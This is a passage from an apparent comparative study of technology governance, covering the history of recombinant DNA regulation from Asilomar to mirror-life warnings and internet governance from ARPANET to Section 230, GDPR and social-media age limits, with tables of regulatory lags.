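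In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from the monkey virus SV40 to bacterial DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in some laboratory animals. That summer Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course in New York State. Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer genes to people. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and decided not to put the DNA into bacteria. His group published a paper describing the joined molecule in 1972.

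Berg's method required several purified enzymes and a lot of skill, so few laboratories could have copied it. Mertz then helped discover that the enzyme EcoRI leaves matching tails on the DNA it cuts, which made joining DNA easy, as Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* recounts. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used EcoRI to combine two plasmids that protected bacteria against different antibiotics, and bacteria that received the combined plasmid resisted both drugs. By the following year, bacteria were copying frog DNA too.

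Biologists now worried about more than Berg's tumour virus. *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so an added gene might spread well beyond the laboratory. Many of the people taking up the method were chemists or geneticists who had never learned to handle dangerous microbes.

### The call for a pause

Boyer described the new method in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. Several people pointed out the hazards that day. The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and by a smaller majority to publish the request in *Science*. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the conference, signed the letter.

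David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalled in a keynote for NIH (2022) that the Academy was slow to respond, so Berg called a few people and formed a committee. It met at MIT in April 1974 and decided to propose a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to some of the research.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Its eleven signatories included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They asked scientists to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic-resistance or toxin genes, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For other animal DNA, they advised care but did not ask for a halt. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They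 also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so someone may have broken it quietly, but no violation is known.

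### Asilomar and its containment levels

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people attended, mostly molecular biologists, with some lawyers, officials and journalists. They argued for days about how dangerous the experiments were. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what scientists and their universities might face in court if anyone was harmed. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study, reports that the talk scared the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day.

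The organizers had hoped to issue the recommendations as their own statement, because they doubted that the participants could agree. But the participants insisted on a vote and approved the recommendations by a large majority. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against them.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) ended the moratorium. It set out four levels of precautions and required the level to match the estimated risk.

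| Level | Main precautions | Example of work at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray | Copying harmless DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria | Copying DNA from mammals or animal viruses |
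| High | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests | Work that could create a severe danger to staff or the public |

The statement also ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms. For other experiments, the signatories expected to revise the levels as they learned more.

The new idea was to use weakened bacteria. Air locks and gloves depend on people using them properly, but a strain that cannot survive outside the laboratory should be safe even if someone spills it. Under the standard the NIH later adopted, no more than one cell in 100 million of such a strain could keep the foreign DNA going outside laboratory conditions. That was very strict for a test tube but less reassuring for a factory, because ten litres of dense culture contain about 10 trillion bacteria, of which 100,000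 could survive. The Asilomar statement accordingly deferred work on more than ten litres if the product might be harmful. According to Grace, the weakened strains turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge panel

The NIH's advisory committee first met the day after Asilomar, and the agency published its guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and a separate scale for weakened bacteria, and they prohibited some experiments. Any institution that wanted NIH money for this research had to follow them and set up a biosafety committee. Companies and privately funded laboratories did not have to do either.

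On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build for moderate-risk experiments. Some Harvard biologists opposed it, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, supported them. In July the council halted moderate- and high-risk recombinant DNA work in the city. It also appointed a panel of eight residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a heating-oil dealer, to decide whether the research was safe enough.

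The panel heard evidence from both sides for several months. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research with some precautions beyond the NIH's, and the council made the added precautions law in February. The ordinance covered every laboratory in Cambridge, including privately funded ones that the NIH could not regulate. It did not drive the industry away, and the biotechnology company Biogen still moved to Cambridge a few years later.

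The panel is good evidence that people outside the field could understand the question and reach a sensible decision. It does not show that they would have made rules quickly from scratch, because they started from guidelines that specialists had spent two years preparing.

### Failed bills and looser rules

Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. The strictest, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have given control to a national commission with a majority of non-scientists. None passed. Biologists lobbied against them, and new evidence suggested that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic. In an interview that Grace quotes, Berg says the bills also failed because politicians lost interest in a ban once the technique looked likely to make money.

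NIH scientists also tested the original fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them in a high-containment laboratory. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH had already begun to relax its guidelines, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that good high schools taught some of these experiments.

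Courts and regulators dealt with the products mostly by applying existing law. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that an inventor could patent a living microbe. The microbe, which broke down oil, was made by an older method of moving plasmids between bacteria, but the ruling made recombinant organisms patentable too. In October 1982 the US Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin from modified bacteria, about five months after the manufacturer applied. It was the first recombinant drug, and it replaced insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle.

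The Coordinated Framework of June 1986 divided responsibility for the products of biotechnology among the US Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Department of Agriculture. The agencies were to judge a product by its characteristics rather than by the method that produced it. The framework came together quickly partly because Congress did not have to pass a new law.

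### Why biologists complied

Governments could not have controlled recombinant DNA research by restricting its materials, as they could with uranium, because the enzymes were soon on sale to anyone. But the NIH paid for most of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the approval he needed, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding.

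The moratorium spread to countries where the NIH funded little research, and breaking it carried no penalty anywhere, so funding can't fully explain why scientists complied. Grace points to the small size of the field, the standing of the signatories and the wish to avoid outside regulation. Breaking the pause would have embarrassed a scientist in front of nearly everyone whose opinion mattered to his career. Observing it required little sacrifice, because it lasted seven months and most experiments could continue. The committee had kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that scientists would accept it.

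Companies also followed the guidelines, although they were not required to. According to Baltimore, everyone in the industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH committee. Grace adds that companies were more careful than most universities because they had more money for safety. They also had to reassure investors and insurers, and an accident might have revived the bills in Congress.

Compliance with the guidelines was very good but not perfect. In early 1977 biologists in San Francisco copied a rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The episode became public only months later, so claims of universal compliance warrant some caution.

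### What critics objected to

The people who wrote the first rules wanted to do the experiments themselves. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy who had served on the Cambridge panel, complained that Asilomar had left out relevant experts in public health and the environment. The organizers also declined to publish a dissenting group's views at length alongside their recommendations. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away the danger if his own work had been at stake. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed colleagues who thought everyone's experiments were risky except their own.

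Other critics thought the scientists had been too cautious. Boyer called the conference "a nightmare", and Cohen said people with contrary opinions were afraid to express them. Both men had signed the call for a moratorium, so they were not opposed to all restraint.

The organizers excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings from the agenda. Berg defends this by saying that the participants had no control over germ warfare and would never have finished if they had also taken on every ethical question. He is probably right about the conference, but nobody else dealt with weapons effectively either. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar with no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, secretly ran a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

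The main objection to the pause is that the hazard proved to be small. Laboratories have since done these experiments on a huge scale under looser rules, so the early precautions can't be the reason that no disaster followed. That does not make the pause a mistake, because its supporters only needed to think a disaster likely enough to justify a seven-month delay. Grace finds no strong argument that the experiments were safe that scientists should have seen in 1974, although biologists still disagree about this.

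It is less clear whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. This would halve the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilization, it would only delay the catastrophe by about a month.

### Modified crops in Europe

Containment did not help with organisms intended for release. jpmarken argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 meeting encouraged biologists to equate physical containment with safety. A modified crop grows in an open field and ends up in food, so the decision to release it affects farmers and shoppers as well as laboratory staff.

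American farmers began planting genetically modified soybeans widely in 1996, with little public reaction. The first shipments reached Europe months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Officials who had insisted that the beef was safe could not easily reassure people about soybeans. European law already required special approval for modified organisms, and from 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new ones. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had caused undue delay, but the dispute continued. Since 2015 EU governments have been able to ban the cultivation of an approved crop, and more than half of them soon did so.

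Europeans accepted recombinant insulin with little protest, so they were not simply rejecting the technique when they opposed modified crops. A diabetic gets an obvious benefit from insulin and can discuss it with a doctor. The first modified crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies, and shoppers often could not tell whether they were eating them. From 1996, British supermarkets successfully sold a modified tomato paste that was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, until opinion turned against all modified food. Choice and price therefore seem to have mattered, but neither was enough once people distrusted the regulators.

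### Later pauses in biology

Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* treats an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until they can meet to sort out the issues, a definition that few events have met.

In January 2012, after two laboratories had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they extended to a year. This was the closest parallel to the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the alarming experiments were already finished, and the main dispute was about publishing them. Journals published both papers in full later in 2012. Virologists who thought the work would help predict pandemics never agreed with epidemiologists who thought it might start one.

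The United States government imposed the next pause in October 2014. After several accidents in federal laboratories, it stopped funding new research expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible. In December 2017, officials replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

Scientists' attempts to restrain their colleagues failed more clearly with gene editing. In December 2015 an international committee chaired by Baltimore said it would be irresponsible to edit human embryos for pregnancy until safety and public support were established. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos for pregnancy anyway. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, but the children had already been born. Disapproval from leading scientists was evidently not enough to stop someone outside their circle.

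In July 2026 the United States government banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which enhances a pathogen in any of several ways that could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). An independent board will review borderline proposals, and a scientist who fails to report prohibited work can lose federal research money for up to five years. Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy relies on federal funding for its force, but it reaches slightly further because universities that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year. It only encourages laboratories without federal money to comply. The ban does not cover purely computational design unless it involves certain foreign countries or institutions.

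Many scientists find the wording too vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, worries that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions continue until agencies issue their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that investing in safe facilities would be better than prohibition. The 1976 rules were much easier to accept because researchers had drafted most of them.

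### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of DNA and, with few exceptions, only one form of the building blocks of proteins. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators might fail against mirror bacteria, because they evolved or were designed to recognize the ordinary forms.

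In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how researchers internationally responded. In February 2025, scientists met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, where participants signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings followed in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

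Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism and that experts think building one would take 10 to 30 years. However, WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) mentions early work towards mirror bacteria. Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, quotes one who does not take the threat seriously at all because nobody has come close to building one.

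Giving up something that nobody can yet make, and that promises few benefits, is easier than stopping popular experiments. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to restrict. Mirror molecules may lead to longer-lasting drugs, and other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, but success at both would make a mirror cell much easier to produce. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that major scientific bodies did not impose a moratorium at once. The US policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. This first rule came 19 months after the warning in *Science* and probably at least a decade before anyone could create such an organism.

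### The four measures for recombinant DNA

The table counts from November 1973, when Cohen and Boyer published their method.

| Measure | Event | Years after November 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, medicine | October 1982, approval of human insulin | 9 |
| First rule | July 1974, the moratorium | 0.7 |
| Lasting settlement, US laboratories | June 1976, the NIH guidelines | 2.6 |
| Lasting settlement, US products | June 1986, the Coordinated Framework | 12.6 |
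| Lasting settlement, EU crops | Not before 2015, when governments gained the right to ban cultivation | more than 41 |
| Professional uptake, biologists | 1976 to the early 1980s, biosafety committees and training become routine | 3 to 8 |
| Social uptake, US food | 1996, widespread planting of modified soybeans | 22 |

The wait for the first rule is longer if measured from 1971, when Pollack telephoned Berg. Berg's decision to hold back his own experiment doesn't count as a rule, because it bound nobody else.

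The NIH guidelines count as a lasting settlement because their system of local committees and grant conditions survived, even though NIH revised the detailed requirements dozens of times. NIH now plans to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy covering all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research. Compliance would still be a condition of NIH funding. The comment period closed on 19 October.

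## The internet, 1969 to the present

The United States government funded the early internet and most early research with recombinant DNA. It used its funding to enforce safety rules in biology, but on the internet it mainly kept out commercial traffic, a restriction it lifted in 1995 (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, *From TCP/IP to MCP*, 2026). After that, a company could build a business on the network without accepting conditions from a research funder.

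### Packets, protocols and permission

A telephone call in the 1960s tied up a line for as long as it lasted, including the silences. Packet switching cuts a message into small pieces, called packets, and sends each one separately, so many people can share a line. A 100,000-byte document becomes about 70 packets of up to 1,500 bytes each. Each packet carries its destination address, and machines called routers pass it along. Routers forward every packet independently and keep no record of the message it belongs to, as *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) explains. If one router fails, packets can take another route.

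The Defense Department built ARPANET, an early packet-switching network, so that researchers could share computers. ARPANET connected its first computer in September 1969 and had four by the end of the year. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999), an account by nine of the people who developed the network, reports that ARPANET's original software could not address computers on other networks and that a single lost packet could halt a program.

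In 1973 Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf began designing common rules, or protocols, for joining networks of any kind. The Internet Protocol (IP) addresses and forwards packets of data. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at each end, where it puts the packets in order and resends any that go missing. All of ARPANET had to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, and after several years of planning the change went surprisingly smoothly.

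Anyone could read the internet's specifications for free. To join, a network's owner had to follow the protocols and find an existing network willing to connect, but did not need a central authority's approval. The National Science Foundation funded a national network for universities from 1985, and it required each university whose connection it paid for to make that connection available to all qualified users on campus. People could also invent new uses freely. When Tim Berners-Lee released the World Wide Web in 1991, network operators did not have to approve it or change any equipment.

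European governments and large manufacturers, including IBM, supported OSI, a set of protocols that competed with TCP/IP. Its committees tried to agree on complete standards before anyone had built working versions, and the results were too complicated to implement easily. By the early 1990s, many of these committees were using email over TCP/IP to organize their work.

The internet's openness made it hard to control. In 1989 it consisted of more than 500 separately managed networks, and GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, found that nobody was responsible for the whole. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most of the protocols, gives governments no formal role. It works by rough consensus, which its members often judge by humming. David Clark, one of the internet's designers, listed its goals in 1988, and *Making the Unaccountable Internet* (2022) notes that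 accountability came last among the seven secondary goals. Clark meant only tracking who used which resources, rather than holding people responsible for what they do, but wrongdoers are also harder to find without such records.

Control was still possible in places. China, for example, filters traffic at the links between its networks and the rest of the world.

### From 14 per cent to 97 per cent

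The number of computers listed on the internet grew from about 200 in 1982 to more than 60,000 in early 1989, but hardly any of the public used it. Pew Research Center cites a 1983 survey in which 10 per cent of American adults had a home computer and 14 per cent of those, or 1.4 per cent of all adults, used it to send and receive information by telephone line. In 1995, 42 per cent of American adults had never heard of the internet.

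The table combines Pew's American surveys with estimates for the world from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

| Year | US adults online | World population online |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 1.4% | no figure |
| 1995 | 14% | no figure |
| 2000 | 52% | 6.5% |
| 2010 | 76% | no figure |
| 2015 | 86% | 43% |
| 2020 | no figure | 60% |
| 2021 | 93% | no figure |
| 2025 | 96% | 74% |
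| 2026 | 97% | 76% |

The share of Americans using the internet rose by 38 percentage points in the five years to 2000 and by 45 points in the next 26. The comparison is approximate because the questions and survey methods changed, but the slowdown is too large for those changes to explain. Older and poorer people came online later. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) puts internet use among people aged 65 and over at 14 per cent in 2000 and 89 per cent in 2026. Economists took years to find a rise in productivity that matched the growth in internet use.

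Worldwide, the internet took much longer to reach half the population, passing that point between 2015 and 2020 (ITU 2015; ITU, *Statistics*). In 2026, 2 billion people remained offline, and the share online was 93 per cent in high-income countries but only 32 per cent in low-income ones. Lack of a signal explains little of the gap, since ITU (2026) estimates that 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network. Price is a more likely obstacle, because a basic mobile data plan costs 1.2 per cent of average income in the median country but 6.1 per cent in the median least developed country.

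### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. It exploited flaws in two common programs, guessed passwords, and used lists of trusted computers that could log in without a password. The worm destroyed no files, but it copied itself so many times that infected machines slowed down or stopped working.

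The press reported that the worm had infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. That figure apparently came from applying an estimate for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to the whole network, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.

The first reports came at nine on Wednesday evening. By late Thursday, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had posted repairs for both flaws, and by Friday evening most sites were clear. Many sites had disconnected for safety, which made it harder for them to get the repairs. In mid-November the Defense Department's research agency set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call, but it could only make recommendations.

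Getting everyone to install repairs took longer. According to GAO, several manufacturers had still not supplied them a month later, and one complained that it needed about twelve versions of each repair for its different machines. Berkeley had also published a repair in October 1988 for a flaw in a file-transfer program. That November and December, intruders used the flaw to enter computers at two research organizations that had not repaired all their machines. Intruders can use a published repair to find the flaw, so publishing it can leave sites that are slow to install it in more danger than before.

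The courts took longer to respond, but they were able to use an existing law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. GAO had worried that the act did not define "access" and had never been used in a worm case. Prosecutors charged Morris under it in 1989, and a jury found him guilty the next year. According to *The Morris Worm*, he was the first person convicted under the act. He received a fine, probation and 400 hours of community service.

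### Fixes that needed everyone

Other technical responses came more slowly than legal ones. The original web protocol, HTTP, sent pages unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read or alter them. Engineers standardized an encrypted version, HTTPS, in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default. Bucknall and colleagues blame the cost of the required certificates and the difficulty of installing them. HTTPS became widespread after a service called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheap and easy to install, browsers began warning visitors about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on its own sites.

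Engineers standardized IPv6, a new version of the Internet Protocol, in 1998, but it still reaches only about half of users. Adoption of a system for authenticating the internet's address directory, introduced in 2005, is still below 10 percent.

An administrator in 1988 could protect a computer by installing a patch, even if other sites did nothing. Changing a shared protocol brings little benefit until others change too, and in the meantime everyone has to support the old version. Replacing broken encryption is difficult for the same reason. The speed of a technical response therefore depends partly on how many people must act before anyone benefits.

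### How Section 230 became law

American legislators responded to the commercial internet within a year. They were reacting partly to a lawsuit against Prodigy, an online service with bulletin boards. An anonymous user had accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for libel. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it screened messages. An earlier court had protected CompuServe, a service that did not screen them. Together the two rulings gave services a reason not to moderate at all. (Stratton Oakmont's founders later pleaded guilty to fraud.)

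Congress added Section 230 to the Communications Decency Act, which became law in February 1996. The section bars treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts, and it protects services that remove material in good faith. The person who wrote a post remains liable for it, and the protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright claims.

The rest of the act restricted online speech by making it a crime to send or display indecent material online where children could see it. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the main parts of that ban, because websites had no practical way to check ages and would have had to withhold lawful material from adults. Section 230 was not part of the case and survived, so an act meant largely to restrict content now mainly protected the companies that carry it.

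Later in 1997, a federal appeals court extended that protection. After the Oklahoma City bombing, someone had posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the victims and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received many threats. He complained repeatedly, but the company was slow to remove the posts. The court held that Section 230 barred his lawsuit even though the company knew about the posts.

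The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998 protects a website from damages for its users' copying only if the site promptly removes material when the copyright owner complains.

### The case for and against the protection

Supporters of Section 230 argue that without it, websites would delete almost anything that attracted a complaint. A single post earns a site almost nothing, while even a successful defence in court may cost tens of thousands of dollars. Experience with copyright suggests this fear is reasonable. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a large sample of removal requests and found that about 30 per cent were questionable. In one request out of 25, the targeted material was not the work the owner had named. Small sites would suffer most because they cannot afford lawyers or large moderation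 teams.

Opponents of Section 230 reply that it gives companies little reason to prevent harm they know about. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr because a former boyfriend had impersonated him there and, by Herrick's account, sent about 1,100 men to his home and workplace. Herrick and others had complained to Grindr around 100 times. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled for Grindr, largely because of Section 230. Herrick could still have sued the former boyfriend, but only Grindr could block the profiles.

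The argument for protecting a site from claims about posts it has never seen is strong, but it weakens once the site has received a credible complaint. Since 2000, European Union law has allowed courts to hold a host liable if it knows that material is illegal and leaves it up, and Europeans still have plenty of places to post. Most of the largest sites are American. Supporters of Section 230 attribute this partly to that law, but American companies also had more investors and a huge single market.

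The protection has become hard to change because companies designed their services around it and judges have applied it in hundreds of cases. Its critics also disagree, with some saying sites remove too much and others too little. Congress did narrow it in 2018 for some claims involving sex trafficking. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, then closed its entire personal-ads section, as supporters of the protection would have predicted.

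When Congress wrote Section 230, about one American adult in seven was online and Facebook did not exist. The Collingridge dilemma applies to the law itself, because Congress set the rule before anyone could know what the industry would become.

### European rules and Australian age limits

The European Union also acted early, with a data protection directive in October 1995 that required member states to give people rights over personal information held by companies and governments. The directive was mostly a response to computer databases, not to the web. Each country wrote and enforced its own version.

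Revising the directive was slow. The European Commission proposed a replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in 2012. Members of the European Parliament put forward nearly 4,000 amendments, and the regulation did not apply until May 2018. It kept most of the directive's principles but made the rules directly binding across the EU and allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

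The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, kept the rule that a host is liable for illegal material it knows about. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks they create, reduce them and pay for independent audits. So much of what people post now passes through a few large companies that they form a chokepoint the early internet lacked. Enforcement is still slow. The Commission proposed the act in December 2020 and five years later imposed the first fine under it, €120 million on the social network X.

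A 1998 US law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Many services therefore set 13 as their minimum age, but for years they did little more than ask for a date of birth, and children lied about their age. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic sites, 28 years after it had rejected the ban on online indecency.

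Australia went further and, since 10 December 2025, has required major social networks to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. The government reported that companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. That suggests the companies took the law seriously, but some children have several accounts and others find ways around the checks, so it is unclear from this figure how many stopped using social media or whether they were better off.

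### Two studies of harm

Australia acted while researchers were still arguing about how much social media harms young people. Some of the best causal evidence comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to American colleges a few at a time. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) matched the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges to a large survey of students' health. They compared changes in students' answers at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job.

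Because Facebook arrived at different colleges at different times, the study can separate its effect from national trends. But the students were adults, and they used a simple website on computers between 2004 and 2006, before smartphones and automated feeds. TikTok's effect on a 13-year-old could be larger or smaller.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's *The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019) gave a much more reassuring result: technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being in three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. In one survey, regularly eating potatoes was associated with well-being nearly as negatively as technology use was. Because researchers can analyse such surveys in many defensible ways, Orben and Przybylski ran tens of thousands of versions of the analysis instead of choosing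 one.

This result does not rule out serious harm. It is a correlation, so it cannot show whether technology makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more of it. Jonathan Haidt, Jean Twenge and others objected that the analysis combined social media with television and games, and boys with girls, which could hide a larger effect on girls who use social media heavily.

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. If use explains 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, the correlation is about 0.06, so a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 0.06 standard deviations lower on well-being. That is close to 0.085, though the two figures measure different things. The importance of such an effect depends on how many people it reaches. If 10 per cent of students have serious symptoms and everyone's score worsens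 by 0.085 standard deviations, the share rises to about 11.6 per cent, assuming scores follow a bell curve. That increase would be hard to notice in a single classroom, but it would mean about 16,000 more cases among a million students.

When courts require proof of harm, uncertainty about a technology's effects can delay regulation for a long time. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed only a correlation with aggression. The Facebook study appeared 18 years after the site opened, and it was possible only because some colleges got access later than others. When nearly everyone adopts a service at once, researchers have no similar group without it for comparison.

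### The four measures for the internet

The table's starting dates for the internet are September 1969, when the first computer joined ARPANET, and April 1995, when the National Science Foundation retired its backbone network and its restrictions on commercial traffic ended.

| Measure | Event | Years after September 1969 | Years after April 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, US universities | September 1988, about 290 campus networks connected | 19 | minus 6.5 |
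| First rule, break-ins | October 1986, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 17 | minus 8.5 |
| First rule, online content | October 1998, removal of copied material on request | 29 | 3.5 |
| Lasting settlement, EU privacy | October 1995, the data protection directive | 26 | 0.5 |
| Lasting settlement, US liability | February 1996, Section 230 | 26 | 1 |
| Professional uptake, website operators | 2017, half of the most popular sites encrypt by default | 48 | 22 |
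| Social uptake, United States | 2000, half of adults online | 31 | 5 |
| Social uptake, world | 2015 to 2020, half of people online | 46 to 51 | 20 to 25 |

The indecency ban of 1996 does not count as a first rule because courts blocked it before anyone could enforce it. Section 230 does not count either because it removed a legal risk and restricted nobody. The privacy directive counts as a settlement because its main principles survived in the GDPR. The Digital Services Act and Australia's age limit are too recent to judge.

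For laws that affect the general public, 1995 is the fairer year to start counting from, because few people outside universities, government and the computer industry used the network before then. The count for security should start earlier, because the research network of the 1980s already had the weaknesses that Morris exploited, and its designers could have fixed them when it had only a few hundred computers.

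## What set the pace in the five cases

Moving the internet's start date from 1969 to 1995 shortens each of its lags by about 25 years, so any ranking of the five cases depends on the start dates chosen. Each row of the table uses one start date. Germ theory and the internet have two rows because each has two reasonable start dates. Where a measure covers several events, the cell gives the shortest and longest lags in years.

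| Case and start date | Adoption lag | First rule | Lasting settlement | Professional uptake | Social uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, 1450 | 26 to 277 | 29 | 114 to 260 | 28 to 100 | more than 50 |
| Germ theory, 1847 (Semmelweis) | 21 to 46 | 0 | 55 | 33 to 50 | about 55 to 65 |
| Germ theory, 1867 (Lister) | 1 to 26 | minus 20 | 35 | 13 to 30 | about 35 to 45 |
| Fission, 1939 | 4 to 10.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 to 36 | 1 to 4 | 6.5 to 18 |
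| Recombinant DNA, 1973 | 9 | 0.7 | 2.6 to more than 41 | 3 to 8 | 22 |
| Internet, 1969 | 19 | 17 to 29 | 26 | 48 | 31 to 51 |
| Internet, 1995 | minus 6.5 | minus 8.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 22 | 5 to 25 |

The internet ranks third in time to its earliest lasting settlement, behind recombinant DNA and fission, if the count starts in 1969, and first if it starts in 1995. Germ theory has the quickest first rule only because the count includes one doctor's order to the students of one clinic. Germany adopted its national epidemics law in 1900, 53 years after that order, while the first papal rule on printing for the whole Church came 37 years after Gutenberg. Wider rules therefore took longer for germ theory than for printing.

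Some differences in pace hold whichever starting point is used, as long as both cases start from the same kind of event. Biologists made their first rule faster than physicists did, whether the count starts from publication or from the first idea. Biologists took 0.7 years from publication, and physicists took 1.5. Biologists took three years from Berg's planned experiment in 1971, and physicists took seven from Szilard's idea of a chain reaction in 1933. Physicists look faster only if their count starts from Hahn's publication and the biologists' count starts from Berg's idea.

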